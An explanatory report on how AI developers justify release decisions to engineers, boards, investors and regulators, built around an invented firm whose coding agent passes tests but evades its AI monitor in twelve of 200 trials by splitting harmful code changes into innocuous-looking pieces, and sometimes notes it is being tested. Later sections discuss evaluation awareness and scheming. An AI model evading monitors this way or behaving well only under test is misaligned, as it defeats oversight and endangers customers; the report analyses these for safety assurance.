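# How AI organisations justify safety decisions to staff, leaders, investors and regulators

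## What has to be justified, and to whom

Companies that build advanced AI systems regularly decide whether a new model is safe enough to release, and then have to explain the decision to engineers, directors, shareholders and government officials who did not make it. Each of these groups can obstruct the company if the explanation does not convince them. The study of these explanations draws on safety engineering, argumentation theory, economics and research into how organisations work. In safety engineering, operators of dangerous plant have had to defend their decisions in writing since the 1960s.

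Larch, an invented developer, has built a coding agent, an AI system that reads a customer's software, writes changes to it and runs them with little supervision. The agent has passed every test that Larch's own rules require. Larch also runs a monitor, a second AI model that reads the agent's changes and holds back suspicious ones. In 200 trials, testers ordered the agent to slip a harmful change into a customer's code, and the monitor caught it in 188. In the other twelve, the agent had split the harm across several small changes that each looked harmless. In some transcripts of ordinary tests, the agent also remarked that it was probably being tested, so its good behaviour there may not carry over to real work.

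Larch could release the agent to everyone, or wait two months and repair the monitor. Its head of safety instead recommends releasing it to 100 business customers for three months, with the monitor on. She has to satisfy the technical staff, who know about the twelve misses, and the chief executive and board, who know that a competitor is about to launch a similar product. Larch plans to sell shares to the public next year, so investors will want to know what the agent could cost them. Regulators will want to know whether the company has followed the law and its own published rules.

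### The decision and the account of it

In this report, a safety decision is a choice to train, release, restrict, delay or withhold an AI system, made partly on grounds of possible harm. Larch's choice, for example, also depends on the competitor and on how many servers it can rent. Test results alone do not settle the decision either. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, told prospective investors in October 2026 that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate.

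A justification consists of the reasons and evidence that decision-makers offer to an audience. These can differ from the reasons that moved them to decide, without anyone lying. Larch's chief executive may want a release this month because of the competitor, and the head of safety may have settled on 100 customers because an engineer she trusts was uneasy. In her memo to the board, she will cite the monitor's catch rate and the cap on customers, and the memo may still be sound. Experienced people also sometimes decide well on grounds that they cannot put into a form an outsider could check.

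Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on a public discussion forum, the person who led the rewrite took significant responsibility for it, described about a year of pushing for the change, and complained that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect that July contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap, rules for risk reports and a section on governance. Readers should judge whether the new rules are good by looking at the rules, whoever pushed for them, but they would probably learn more from the post about how long the rules will last.

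### The parts of a safety case

A safety case is safety engineers' standard form for a justification that has to survive inspection. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The developer writes it, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and it then goes to whoever must approve or reject it. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer has shown otherwise.

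*The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, gives clear, plain definitions of the parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that someone can show to be true or false, evidence is the facts that support it, and the argument explains how those facts bear on the claim. The regulator's example of a claim is that reactor fuel will stay intact as a barrier to radioactive release during normal operation and foreseeable faults.

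A claim about an AI system needs the same precision. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worked through the case of a fictional robotics company that wants a coding agent to write its product code. Their top-level claim is that the agent, including any updates, has a probability below 1 in 10,000 of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. They define unacceptable harm as a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. Take away the number, the period or the definition of harm, and nobody could ever show the claim to be false. Larch could write its own case on the same pattern in three lines:

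The claim is that, during a three-month release to 100 business customers with the monitor on, the chance that the agent causes a death or more than $10 million of damage is below 1 in 10,000. The argument is that damage on that scale requires a harmful change to get past both the monitor and the customer's own reviewer, and that the agent will very rarely attempt such a change. The evidence is that the monitor caught 188 of the 200 harmful changes that testers ordered the agent to make.

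A safety claim applies only to the setting it specifies, so Larch would need a new safety case if it admitted a thousand customers or let the release run into a fourth month. The Office for Nuclear Regulation likewise expects every safety case to state the period for which it is valid.

Most of the difficulty is in the middle line. The monitor missed 12 changes in 200, or 6%. Suppose that customers' reviewers would miss half of those. Then 3% of harmful changes get through, and to stay under 1 in 10,000, the expected number of seriously harmful attempts across all 100 customers over the three months must be below 1/300 (0.0001 divided by 0.03). Larch can't estimate that number from the 200 trials, because testers ordered every attempt. It needs separate evidence of how often the agent would attempt serious harm unprompted, and the transcripts in which the agent guessed that it was being tested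 weaken that evidence. Good test results presented without an argument would have hidden this gap.

Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case must be about an outcome. A claim about process, such as "We ran the best available tests", can be true of a dangerous system. Engineers still disagree about what makes a case sound. For instance, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most safety cases for AI justify a finished system, when they should follow the system from design to retirement.

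Even with a perfect case, some risk remains after the safeguards, and someone has to accept this residual risk. In Larch's claim, it is up to 1 in 10,000. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. It adds that acceptability is a social matter, which depends on who bears the risk and what else is at stake. An engineer can estimate the risk, but the estimate doesn't settle whether 100 customers, and the people who depend on their software, should live with it.

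### Where the practice came from

Safety cases developed in British heavy industry, largely after disasters. After the Windscale fire of 1957, in which a plutonium-producing reactor burned for hours, Britain passed its first Nuclear Installations Act and set up a nuclear inspectorate (NEI Magazine, *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*). Feakins and colleagues date the first formal use of safety cases to the nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) describes how the idea spread to the chemical industry, where an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, the Seveso disaster in Italy led to a European directive, and from 1984 British manufacturers with major hazards on site had to write a safety report. Offshore oil followed later, after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people in 1988. The inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that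 operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*).

Older rules often specified exactly what a company had to do, down to who must inspect a power press after someone had set its tools. Under a safety case regime, the regulator sets a goal and the company must show how it will meet that goal. Wilkinson, an offshore safety official, reasons that only the operator knows the installation well enough to analyse it. The regulator challenges the analysis and can prohibit the activity if the case has serious shortcomings.

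Wilkinson thinks the process of writing a safety case does more good than the finished document. One offshore operator, while preparing its case, noticed long stretches of pressure-relief pipe with no emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million on modifications. He also admits that some poor installations had safety cases that made them look better than they were. Buhl and colleagues report little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do. Wilkinson says the system depends on a competent, independent regulator who can say no. A developer that writes safety cases only for its own use doesn't have that check on them.

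### The other documents

Larch's safety case will circulate alongside several other documents that have different writers and readers. One is the safety framework, the company's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. It covers all of a developer's models, whereas a safety case covers one system. Senior staff write it, their colleagues have to follow it, and regulators increasingly read it. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven companies that have followed and names laws in California, New York and the European Union that have built on such frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and in other high-risk industries.

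According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most frameworks cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour by AI. They differ over where the danger thresholds lie, how often the company tests, and whether it promises to delete a dangerous model or only to pause development. Larch's agent has passed every test in Larch's framework, but because thresholds differ between frameworks, this shows that the agent is safe only if Larch put its own in the right places. Buhl and colleagues therefore want a safety case to justify the framework as well as show that the developer follows it.

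On the day of release, Larch will publish a system card, its public report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Larch's researchers write most of it, for customers, outside researchers, journalists and rivals. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that system cards frequently cite the findings of outside testers, some of whom had access to non-public information. A system card does not have to include an argument that the results are good enough.

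A risk report is a developer's periodic assessment of the dangers its systems pose and how well its safeguards work. Company staff also write this document, but more people can question it. Anthropic's policy has rules for publishing risk reports, redacting them and sending them to external reviewers. According to Anthropic's list of changes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review since April 2026, and it approves the choice of reviewers. The Trust is an outside body with power over appointments to Anthropic's board.

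Regulatory filings are documents that the law requires a company to submit to a public authority. Lawyers usually have final say over the text, and the authority may see material that the public does not. In the United States, a company that wants to sell shares to the public usually registers them on Form S-1 with the SEC, the federal securities regulator. The SEC's guide *What is a Registration Statement?* (2024) explains the form's two parts. One is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, finances, management and risk factors, and which must be delivered to everyone who buys the shares or is offered them. The other contains information that the company must give the SEC but does not have to deliver to investors.

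In a prospectus, "risk" means risk to the buyer of the shares. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that nearly a third of the company's 335-page filing of October 2026 concerns risks. Yet Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* that the filing contains little about the risks to everybody else. Larch's twelve missed changes would appear in its prospectus, if at all, as possible lawsuits and lost customers.

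A complete set of these documents proves less than it once did. Barrett and colleagues point out that companies now make such decisions under time pressure and may use AI to draft the documents, so a company can have both a safety case and a system card even if its decision-makers do not understand the system.

### Four audiences

In a nuclear plant, one safety case has to serve plant operators, senior managers and engineers. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects the company to write it in layers, with a summary on top that makes sense by itself and technical detail underneath for those who need it. Layers help when readers want the same answer in different amounts of detail, but Larch's four audiences want answers to different questions.

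| Audience | The question it asks | What it can do if unconvinced | What it stands to lose | How much it can check for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | Does the evidence support the claim? | Object, refuse to sign off, resign, speak out | Professional standing, a job, a clear conscience | A great deal: they can rerun tests and read transcripts, if the company gives them access |
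| Executives and boards | Is the remaining risk worth accepting, and what would delay cost? | Block, delay or restrict the release | Revenue, market position, their posts, sometimes personal liability | Little at first hand, but they can question staff and commission outside reviews |
| Investors | What could this do to the value of the company? | Refuse to buy, sell, vote against directors, sue over misleading statements | Money | Very little beyond what the company discloses |
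| Regulators | Has the company met its duties, and can it prove it? | Demand information, impose penalties, in some industries stop the activity | Public trust, and the blame if harm follows | Whatever the law lets them demand and their own experts can interpret |

The table shows that Larch's engineers are best able to check its claim but have the least formal power to stop the release. The board, which has the most power, must rely largely on what the engineers report. Those reports can lose information before they reach the board. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

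Investors and regulators are further removed from the work. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors give full reports to boards and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while other outsiders get summaries or redacted versions. There are good reasons to leave some details out of the public version. If Larch published exactly how the agent got twelve changes past the monitor, others could copy the method.

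Customers and the public also have an interest in the agent. Customers can take their business elsewhere, but they may need Larch's reasoning to make their own safety argument. Barrett and colleagues found that companies that build on a frontier model would benefit from the developer's safety case, but that developers do not currently make these available. Members of the public have no contract with Larch and no vote on its board, though some use software that the agent will change. Habli would involve affected people in the decision, either directly or through representatives they trust, who he says could include regulators.

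## Why the same argument convinces one audience and not another

Larch's head of safety could send everyone the same memo, and it might satisfy the chief executive, worry an engineer and mean little to an investor, even if all three read it carefully. People who accept the same evidence can still disagree about a decision because some doubt that the evidence supports the claim, or because they rank the competing considerations differently, start with different estimates of the danger, or have different amounts to gain and lose.

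### Doubts about the step from evidence to claim

In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin divided everyday arguments into six parts. Two of them, the claim and the data, closely match the claim and evidence in a safety case. The warrant is the rule, usually unstated, that justifies the step from the data to the claim. Backing is whatever supports the warrant. A qualifier, such as "probably", shows how strongly the speaker holds the claim, and a rebuttal is a circumstance in which the step would fail. Safety engineers use "defeater" for any specific reason that, if true, would undermine a claim or the step leading to it.

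In Larch's case, the data are the monitor's 188 catches in 200 trials. The claim is that the monitor will probably catch about 94% of harmful changes in customers' code. The warrant is that changes the agent makes on a tester's orders are as easy to spot as changes it would make unprompted. Larch might support the warrant with a review of harmful changes that other coding agents have made in real use. A defeater would be evidence that the agent hides harmful changes better when it makes them unprompted.

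Two engineers who built the monitor would probably not state the warrant to each other, because both take it for granted. A colleague who has read the transcripts in which the agent guessed that it was being tested may accept the 188 catches but reject the warrant. A director may have no opinion about either and reason instead that the head of safety was right about earlier launches, so she is probably right about this one. A government official might accept the engineers' warrant but doubt that a company can use its own test to show that it has met its duties.

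Running more trials would not convince the doubtful colleague. If Larch ran 2,000 trials instead of 200, the statistical uncertainty in the catch rate would shrink from roughly three percentage points either way to one. But testers would still have ordered every attempt, so the colleague would have the same objection.

Toulmin also held that some of the standards for judging arguments vary from field to field. A court may refuse to hear evidence that the police obtained illegally, while a historian would use it. Some readers have concluded that nobody outside a field can criticise its warrants, in which case Larch's engineers and lawyers could each be right by their own field's standards. Bermejo-Luque, in *Toulmin's Model of Argument and the Question of Relativism*, argues that the model does not entail this sort of relativism. Larch's case seems to support her. The engineers' warrant is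 about how the agent behaves, so Larch could check it by letting the agent work unprompted in a copy of a customer's system. If the agent hid harmful changes better there, everyone who relied on the warrant was mistaken, whatever their profession.

Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca argue in *The New Rhetoric*, published in English in 1969, that a speaker always addresses an audience and has to begin from things that audience already accepts. An argument that starts from the published catch rate will therefore not persuade someone who doesn't trust Larch to publish its failures. Bench-Capon, in *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks*, quotes Perelman's view that people who disagree about a decision need not have made any "error of logic or calculation". They may disagree about which rule applies, which ends matter, what their values mean or how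 to describe the facts. A judge, for instance, often hears two sound arguments and has to prefer one, then give reasons that will persuade the parties, other judges and the public.

### Different priorities

Trevor Bench-Capon, a computer scientist at the University of Liverpool, turned Perelman's idea into a formal model. His *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* includes an example of a debate about income tax. One person wants to raise the tax to promote equality, and another wants to keep it down to reward enterprise. Each can accept that the other's argument is sound and their aim is good, but neither will back down because they disagree about which aim matters more.

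A value-based argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments, a list of which arguments attack which, a set of values, a rule that assigns one value to each argument, and a set of audiences. Each audience is simply a ranking of the values. If argument X attacks argument Y, the attack succeeds unless the audience ranks Y's value above X's. It therefore succeeds when both arguments promote the same value. Bench-Capon calls a successful attack a defeat, and writes the condition roughly like this:

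X defeats Y for audience *a* if X attacks Y and *a* does not prefer val(Y) to val(X).

The audience should then accept as many arguments as it can, provided that no accepted argument defeats another and that the accepted arguments defeat any outside argument that defeats one of them. Each ranking of values leads to exactly one such set, as long as no cycle of attacks consists only of arguments that promote the same value.

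Suppose that the debate at Larch comes down to three arguments:

- A: Larch should release the agent, because customers are waiting for it. (Revenue)
- B, which attacks A: Larch should hold the agent back, because the tests cannot rule out harm. (Safety)
- C, which attacks B: Larch followed the required procedure, so it has no need to hold the agent back. (Legal compliance)

A safety researcher ranks safety first, then compliance, then revenue. For her, C's attack on B fails because she ranks safety above compliance, and B's attack on A succeeds because she ranks safety above revenue. She therefore accepts B and C, and her answer is to hold. She can accept that Larch followed the procedure and still think that this doesn't answer the worry about harm.

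A compliance officer ranks compliance first, then safety, then revenue. For him, C defeats B. B would otherwise defeat A, since he too ranks safety above revenue, but with B defeated, no remaining argument attacks A. He accepts A and C, so he decides to release. He and the researcher accept the same facts, recognise the same three values and agree that safety matters more than revenue, yet they reach opposite decisions.

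Three values allow six rankings. The last column of the table gives the decision after everyone has learned that Larch skipped a required test.

| Ranking, highest first | Arguments accepted | Decision | Decision if Larch skipped a required test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, compliance, revenue | B, C | Hold | Hold |
| Safety, revenue, compliance | B, C | Hold | Hold |
| Compliance, safety, revenue | A, C | Release | Hold |
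| Compliance, revenue, safety | A, C | Release | Release |
| Revenue, safety, compliance | A, B, C | Release | Release |
| Revenue, compliance, safety | A, C | Release | Release |

Only an audience that ranks safety above both other values will hold the agent back based on the original arguments. The audience in the fifth row accepts every argument in the debate, including B, and still releases the agent. Giving this audience more proof that the tests cannot rule out harm will not change its decision, because it already agrees.

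The last column depends on how the model handles agreed facts. Bench-Capon treats fact as a special value that every audience must rank highest, reasoning that people may choose between life and property but may not ignore the facts. "Larch skipped a required test" is a factual argument that attacks C, so it defeats C for every audience. The compliance officer then has no answer to B, so he switches from release to hold without changing his ranking of values. The other five audiences do not change their decisions, even though the fact is relevant and undisputed.

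Disputed facts are harder to handle. Suppose one engineer says Larch skipped the test and another says the test ran but the log is incomplete. Their arguments defeat each other, and the compliance officer could reasonably believe either. Bench-Capon lets the person who needs persuading choose whichever version suits him, so the speaker must either settle the fact beforehand or have an argument that works under either version. This seems about right for safety decisions, because until Larch knows whether its agent behaves differently under test, a sceptic is free to assume that it does.

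Bench-Capon calls an argument objectively acceptable if every audience should accept it, however that audience ranks the values. C has this status in the original debate, but it does not settle the dispute because people disagree about what follows from it. The head of safety could try to give A the same status by adding argument D, that customers who cannot get Larch's agent will use a competitor's with no monitor, so a monitored release would reduce harm overall. D attacks B and promotes the same value, safety, so its attack succeeds under every ranking. All six audiences would then accept the release unless somebody found an answer to D. The general advice is to answer an objection with an argument that appeals to the objector's own value. This works for bad arguments too, and the model does not test whether D is true.

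The model also leaves out how much is at stake. In the model, someone who ranks safety above revenue will give up any amount of revenue to avoid any amount of harm, and few people think like that. It also assumes that everyone agrees on which arguments are being considered and which attack which. It therefore doesn't cover the colleague who rejects the engineers' warrant, because that disagreement arises before the point where the model starts.

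### Do people argue this way?

Bodanza and Freidin (2023) tested the model on students in Argentina in four experiments, with 64, 62, 56 and 74 participants (*Confronting value-based argumentation frameworks with people's assessment of argument strength*). The experiments did not concern AI, and none of the students had studied logic or argumentation.

In the first, the students read about a diabetic woman who loses her insulin and breaks into an acquaintance's house to take some of the acquaintance's. They then saw four arguments about whether she may take the insulin and whether she must replace it. Nearly all the students (94%) connected the argument about infringing property with the right to property alone. Bench-Capon had also classed the argument that she may take the insulin if she replaces it as one about property, but only one student agreed. The rest connected it with life, with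 both values or with neither.

The model predicted the students' choices correctly about 70% of the time. A simpler rule, based only on which value an argument promoted and how highly the student rated that value, was correct about 72% of the time. In the second experiment, which used the same story but asked students to rate each value separately, the model was correct 69% of the time and the simpler rule 63%. These gaps are small. The students' values were clearly related to what they accepted, but keeping track of which argument attacked which added little to the accuracy of the predictions.

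In the third experiment, a harder test, students judged an argument that a defendant should be convicted because the evidence showed he was responsible, and a reply that the evidence could not be used because it had been obtained illegally. According to the model, every audience should accept the reply. People who rank legality above evidence should accept only the reply, while those who rank evidence above legality can accept both arguments. But only 27% of the students accepted the reply alone, and another 14% accepted both. Bodanza and Freidin then examined 27 students who had identified the values as expected and ranked evidence at least as high as legality. Only six of them answered as the model predicts. Of the nine who ranked evidence higher, eight accepted only the argument for conviction.

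If this result carries over to Larch, the safety researcher in the first row of the table is more likely to treat the point about procedure as a losing argument and stop listening to it than to grant that the company followed the procedure and explain that safety outweighs it. Bodanza and Freidin acknowledge another explanation, that the students may have thought the two arguments attacked each other. In that case the model would have predicted their choices better.

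In the second experiment, the researchers invited students to add any important argument that was missing, and 19 of the 62 wrote an argument or comment. Eleven of these opposed the suggestion that the woman need not replace the insulin, for instance because the owner might need it that day. So an audience may reject a memo because of an argument that the memo doesn't mention. In the fourth experiment, each student judged two versions of a criminal case with the same structure, one in which the first argument favoured acquittal and one in which it favoured conviction. Around a fifth of the students changed the relative importance they gave to evidence and legality, with a slight shift towards whichever value helped the defendant. The sample was too small to show any significant effect on which arguments they accepted. But an executive who already wants to launch might similarly give procedure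 more weight when it supports launching.

### Different starting beliefs

Two people can agree on how reliable a test is, interpret its result correctly and still disagree widely about the risk, because they disagreed widely before the test. Suppose a safe model has a 95% chance of passing a test and a dangerous one has a 50% chance. Before the test, an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, and a director thinks there is a 1% chance. If the model passes, the engineer's estimate should fall to about 5.5% and the director's to about 0.5%.

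Bayes' rule tells both of them how to revise their estimates. If *p* is the probability of danger before the test, then the probability after a pass is:

0.5*p* / (0.5*p* + 0.95(1 − *p*))

For the engineer, this is 0.05 divided by 0.905, or about 5.5%. For the director, it is 0.005 divided by 0.9455, or about 0.5%. Both have correctly cut their estimates roughly in half, but the engineer is still about ten times as worried as the director.

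Further passes would lower the engineer's estimate only slowly. He would need four in a row to reach 0.8%, just below the director's starting estimate. Even this assumes that the tests are independent, so that a dangerous model that passes one is no more likely to pass the next. If a dangerous model passes because it recognises tests, it will probably recognise all four, and the engineer will learn very little from the last three passes.

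A better test is more informative than several repeats of a weak one. If a dangerous model had only a 5% chance of passing, a single pass would lower the engineer's estimate that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 0.6%. A failure also changes people's estimates much more than a pass does, at least with the original test, because a safe model rarely fails it. After one failure, the engineer's estimate would rise from 10% to about 53%, and the director's from 1% to about 9%.

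People may disagree about the test as well as about the model. The numbers 0.95 and 0.5 are in effect the warrant in numerical form, since they determine how far a pass should count in favour of safety. A second engineer starts with the same 10% estimate as the first, but because she has read Larch's transcripts, she thinks a dangerous agent would recognise the test and pass it 90% of the time. For her, a pass lowers the risk only to about 9.5%. She disagrees with the first engineer only about the test, which she thinks is nearly useless, though the director might take her for a stubborn pessimist. A listener who suspects that Larch would hide a failure has a similar reason to discount a reported pass.

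It is therefore a good idea to ask people for their estimates before showing them the results. If the head of safety knew that the first engineer's estimate was 10%, she would know in advance that one pass of a weak test could not bring it below 5%, and she could spend the money on a better test.

### Different stakes

Even people who agree about the probability of harm may disagree about whether it is low enough. Let B be the benefit of a release if the model is safe, and H the loss if it is not. If the probability of harm is *p*, then on average the release gains (1 − *p*)B and loses *p*H. The gain is larger than the loss when:

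*p* < B / (B + H)

With B = 1 and H = 99, the release is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 1%. With H = 9, the limit is 10%. Larch's claimed residual risk of 1 in 10,000 would be low enough for anyone whose loss from the harm is less than 9,999 times the benefit. The safety researcher in the earlier example refuses to trade any safety for any revenue, so she behaves as if H were infinite, and no test could satisfy her completely.

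Outsiders can easily misread how beliefs and stakes combine. The next table shows how the same pass affects four people, assuming that a dangerous model will certainly cause harm if Larch releases it.

| | Starts at 10%, about 5.5% after the pass | Starts at 1%, about 0.5% after the pass |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 9, so a limit of 10% | The pass persuades them to release | They would have released without the test |
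| Loss of 99, so a limit of 1% | They still refuse | The pass persuades them to release |

The test changes two of the four decisions. The person at the top right would have made the same decision without it, but may still sincerely praise it. The person at the bottom left may seem to have ignored the evidence, even though they revised their estimate exactly as much as they should have.

Limited liability gives shareholders a smaller H than other people. Under this rule, which applies to nearly all companies that sell shares to the public, shareholders can lose what they paid for their shares but do not have to pay the company's debts. Suppose that a release would bring Larch a gain of 1 if the agent is safe and cause damage of 99 if it is not, and that the whole company is worth 9. If the worst happens, Larch pays out 9 and goes bankrupt. The remaining 90 falls on customers, their users,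 insurers or the state. The shareholders' limit is therefore 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, while the limit for everyone taken together is 1%. (This counts only Larch's own gain as a benefit. If customers gain too, the limit for everyone is somewhat higher.)

Between these limits, a release can be a good bet for shareholders but a bad one overall. At the engineer's estimate of 5.5%, shareholders gain about 0.45 on average, while everyone together loses about 4.5. A fund manager who finds the safety argument adequate may therefore be reasoning correctly about her clients' money. The size of her holding makes no difference, because someone who owns a thousandth of Larch has a thousandth of both the gain and the capped loss. Owning shares in Larch's customers as well would make a difference, because her clients would then bear some of the other 90.

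A smaller release can bring the two limits closer together. If Larch admits a tenth as many customers, and this cuts both the benefit and the damage to a tenth, the benefit becomes 0.1 and the damage 9.9. The limit for everyone together is still 1%, because both numbers shrank in proportion. But Larch can now pay for nearly all the damage, so its shareholders would risk losing 9 to gain 0.1, and their limit drops from 10% to about 1.1%. This is a reason to cap the number of customers even if Larch learns nothing about the agent from the trial.

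The limit also depends on what people think the alternative is. The chief executive may be comparing a release now with no release, while an engineer compares it with a release in two months, after Larch has repaired the monitor. Suppose the delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth and the repair would remove the danger. If the agent is safe, releasing now gains only 0.1. If it is dangerous, releasing now causes damage of 99 and loses the 0.9 that Larch would have earned after the repair, a total loss of 99.9. The limit for everyone together falls from 1% to 0.1%. Two people may therefore agree on the probability of harm, the damage and the value of the product, yet disagree about releasing now because they are comparing it with different alternatives.

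### Finding out which disagreement it is

Real audiences differ in several of these ways at once, and someone who says only "I'm not convinced" does not reveal which. Researchers have tried to map how the people around an AI system differ, sometimes by simulating them instead of asking them. *Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to list stakeholders for three systems, such as surgeons, patients and nurses for a medical assistant. Software built on language models then judged which risks applied to each stakeholder. The simulated stakeholders disagreed about 20 of 30 risks for a fraud detector, 14 of 25 for a self-driving vehicle and 10 of 47 for the medical assistant.

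This is weak evidence about real people. No surgeon or patient answered a question, so the results may reflect only what a language model associates with the word "surgeon". The method also tends to produce disagreement. Yadav and colleagues counted a conflict whenever any two of the eight or nine stakeholders differed, so one odd answer was enough. They also kept a risk on a stakeholder's list only if it appeared under every rewording of the question that produced any risks.

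Results from the students in Argentina and these simulated stakeholders cannot show how real engineers, directors, investors and regulators respond to the same AI safety argument. The arithmetic about beliefs and stakes is sound, but it describes how people should reason if they have put numbers on both, and many people never have. A direct experiment would give one safety case to members of all four groups and record each reader's verdict, their estimate of the risk before and after reading, the highest risk they would accept, the alternative they had in mind and the step in the argument they trusted least.

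Larch's head of safety could ask one reluctant director the same questions. If he thinks the risk is 5% and would accept 1%, she needs stronger evidence. If he barely changed his estimate after reading the results, he probably doubts the test, and she should ask him what a dangerous agent would have done differently. If he puts the risk at 0.5%, would accept 1% and still says no, more testing is unlikely to help. She would do better to ask what he thinks she has ranked too low.

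## What convinces technical staff

Larch's engineers and safety researchers will probably spend much more time on how the testers got the figure of 188 catches in 200 trials than on the figure itself.

Technical staff might first ask what the trials measured. The testers counted how often the monitor held back harmful changes, but not how often it held back harmless ones. If it constantly holds back harmless changes, customers will soon approve everything it flags. Staff would also ask whether the trials resembled real work. If each trial was ten minutes' work on a small practice program, the result may not apply to a week's work on a bank's software.

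Staff will also want to know how hard anyone tried to prove the claim wrong. Testers who spent a month looking for changes that the monitor would miss have better evidence than testers who stopped once the catch rate looked acceptable. The head of safety should be able to say what result would change her mind, such as a catch rate below 85% on customers' own code. If no result would have led her to recommend against release, her colleagues will have reason to doubt that the tests affected her recommendation.

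Engineers in other industries check arguments in much the same way. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports interviews with 19 people who had written or assessed safety cases and similar documents for real systems. All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent experts. Five described a stricter version in which the reviewer checks whether the premises support the conclusion at each step of the argument. The interviewees were professional contacts of the researchers and worked in a range of safety-critical industries, so the results may not hold for staff at AI developers.

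### What 300 clean runs can prove

Suppose that Larch also lets the agent work unprompted on 300 ordinary tasks, and it never makes a harmful change. If the agent fails with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.0099

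The bound is therefore about 1%. If the true failure rate were higher, Larch would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of getting 300 clean runs. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three estimates the bound as 3 divided by the number of clean runs.

At a million runs a day, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 failures a day. The true rate may be lower, or even zero, but 300 clean runs cannot rule out 1%. To lower the bound to one failure a day, Larch would need about 3 million clean runs.

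Rare disasters are much harder to rule out. Larch's safety case requires the expected number of seriously harmful attempts during the three-month release to be below 1/300. Suppose each of the 100 customers runs the agent 1,000 times a day for 90 days, for a total of 9 million runs. Then fewer than one run in 2.7 billion can contain such an attempt, and Larch would need about 8 billion clean runs to show this by counting. It can't do that, so most of the support has to come from elsewhere, such as strict limits on which systems the agent can reach.

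Even the 1% bound depends on conditions that real tests often fail to meet. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, warn that statistical arguments are sensitive to the choice of metric, to biased data, and to the assumptions that runs are independent and conditions stay the same. At Larch, this could go wrong in several ways:

- The 300 runs might be 30 tasks repeated ten times each. If the agent always does the same thing on the same task, Larch really has 30 runs, and the bound is nearly 10%.
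- The people scoring the runs might notice only half of the harmful changes. The bound then doubles to 2%.
- Larch might have repaired the agent after each failure and rerun the same tasks until all were clean. It would then know that the agent can pass those tasks, and little more.
- None of the tasks might have involved payment software, which some customers will certainly ask the agent to edit.
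- The model underneath the agent might change. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications rely on a model that another company maintains and can update without notice.

Hostile users cause a further problem because they don't choose tasks at random. If the agent fails on 1% of possible requests, an attacker will look for that 1%.

### Models that recognise tests

Engineers face most of these difficulties when testing valves too, but some AI models, unlike valves, can apparently detect that they are being tested. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 reported that the model remarked on being evaluated in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

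Suppose that Larch's agent recognised the test in 9% of its 300 runs and behaved well in those runs only for that reason. The other 273 runs would be informative, and the bound would rise only from 1.0% to 1.1%. But a model can recognise a test without remarking on it. If the agent recognised the test in 90% of the runs, only 30 would be informative, and the bound would be nearly 10%. If it recognised the test in all of them, the runs would provide no evidence of how it behaves with customers. The share of transcripts that contain such remarks is therefore a poor estimate of how many runs are uninformative.

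*The Evaluation Differential* lists four kinds of evidence that a model recognises tests. It puts a difference in behaviour between tests and ordinary use first, because outsiders can look for this without access to the laboratory. The others are remarks by the model, internal signs of recognition, and sensitivity to cues that suggest a test. The paper argues that a developer that has documented a model behaving differently in tests must narrow its safety claims, whatever causes the difference.

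Specialists may read a good result differently if the model could recognise the test. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, trained models not to scheme (covertly pursue unintended aims). Feakins and colleagues cite the work as an example of risk reduction, with the rate of scheming falling from over 10% to under 1%. But *The Evaluation Differential* notes that the training also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the drop may have come from models learning to recognise the test rather than becoming less likely to scheme.

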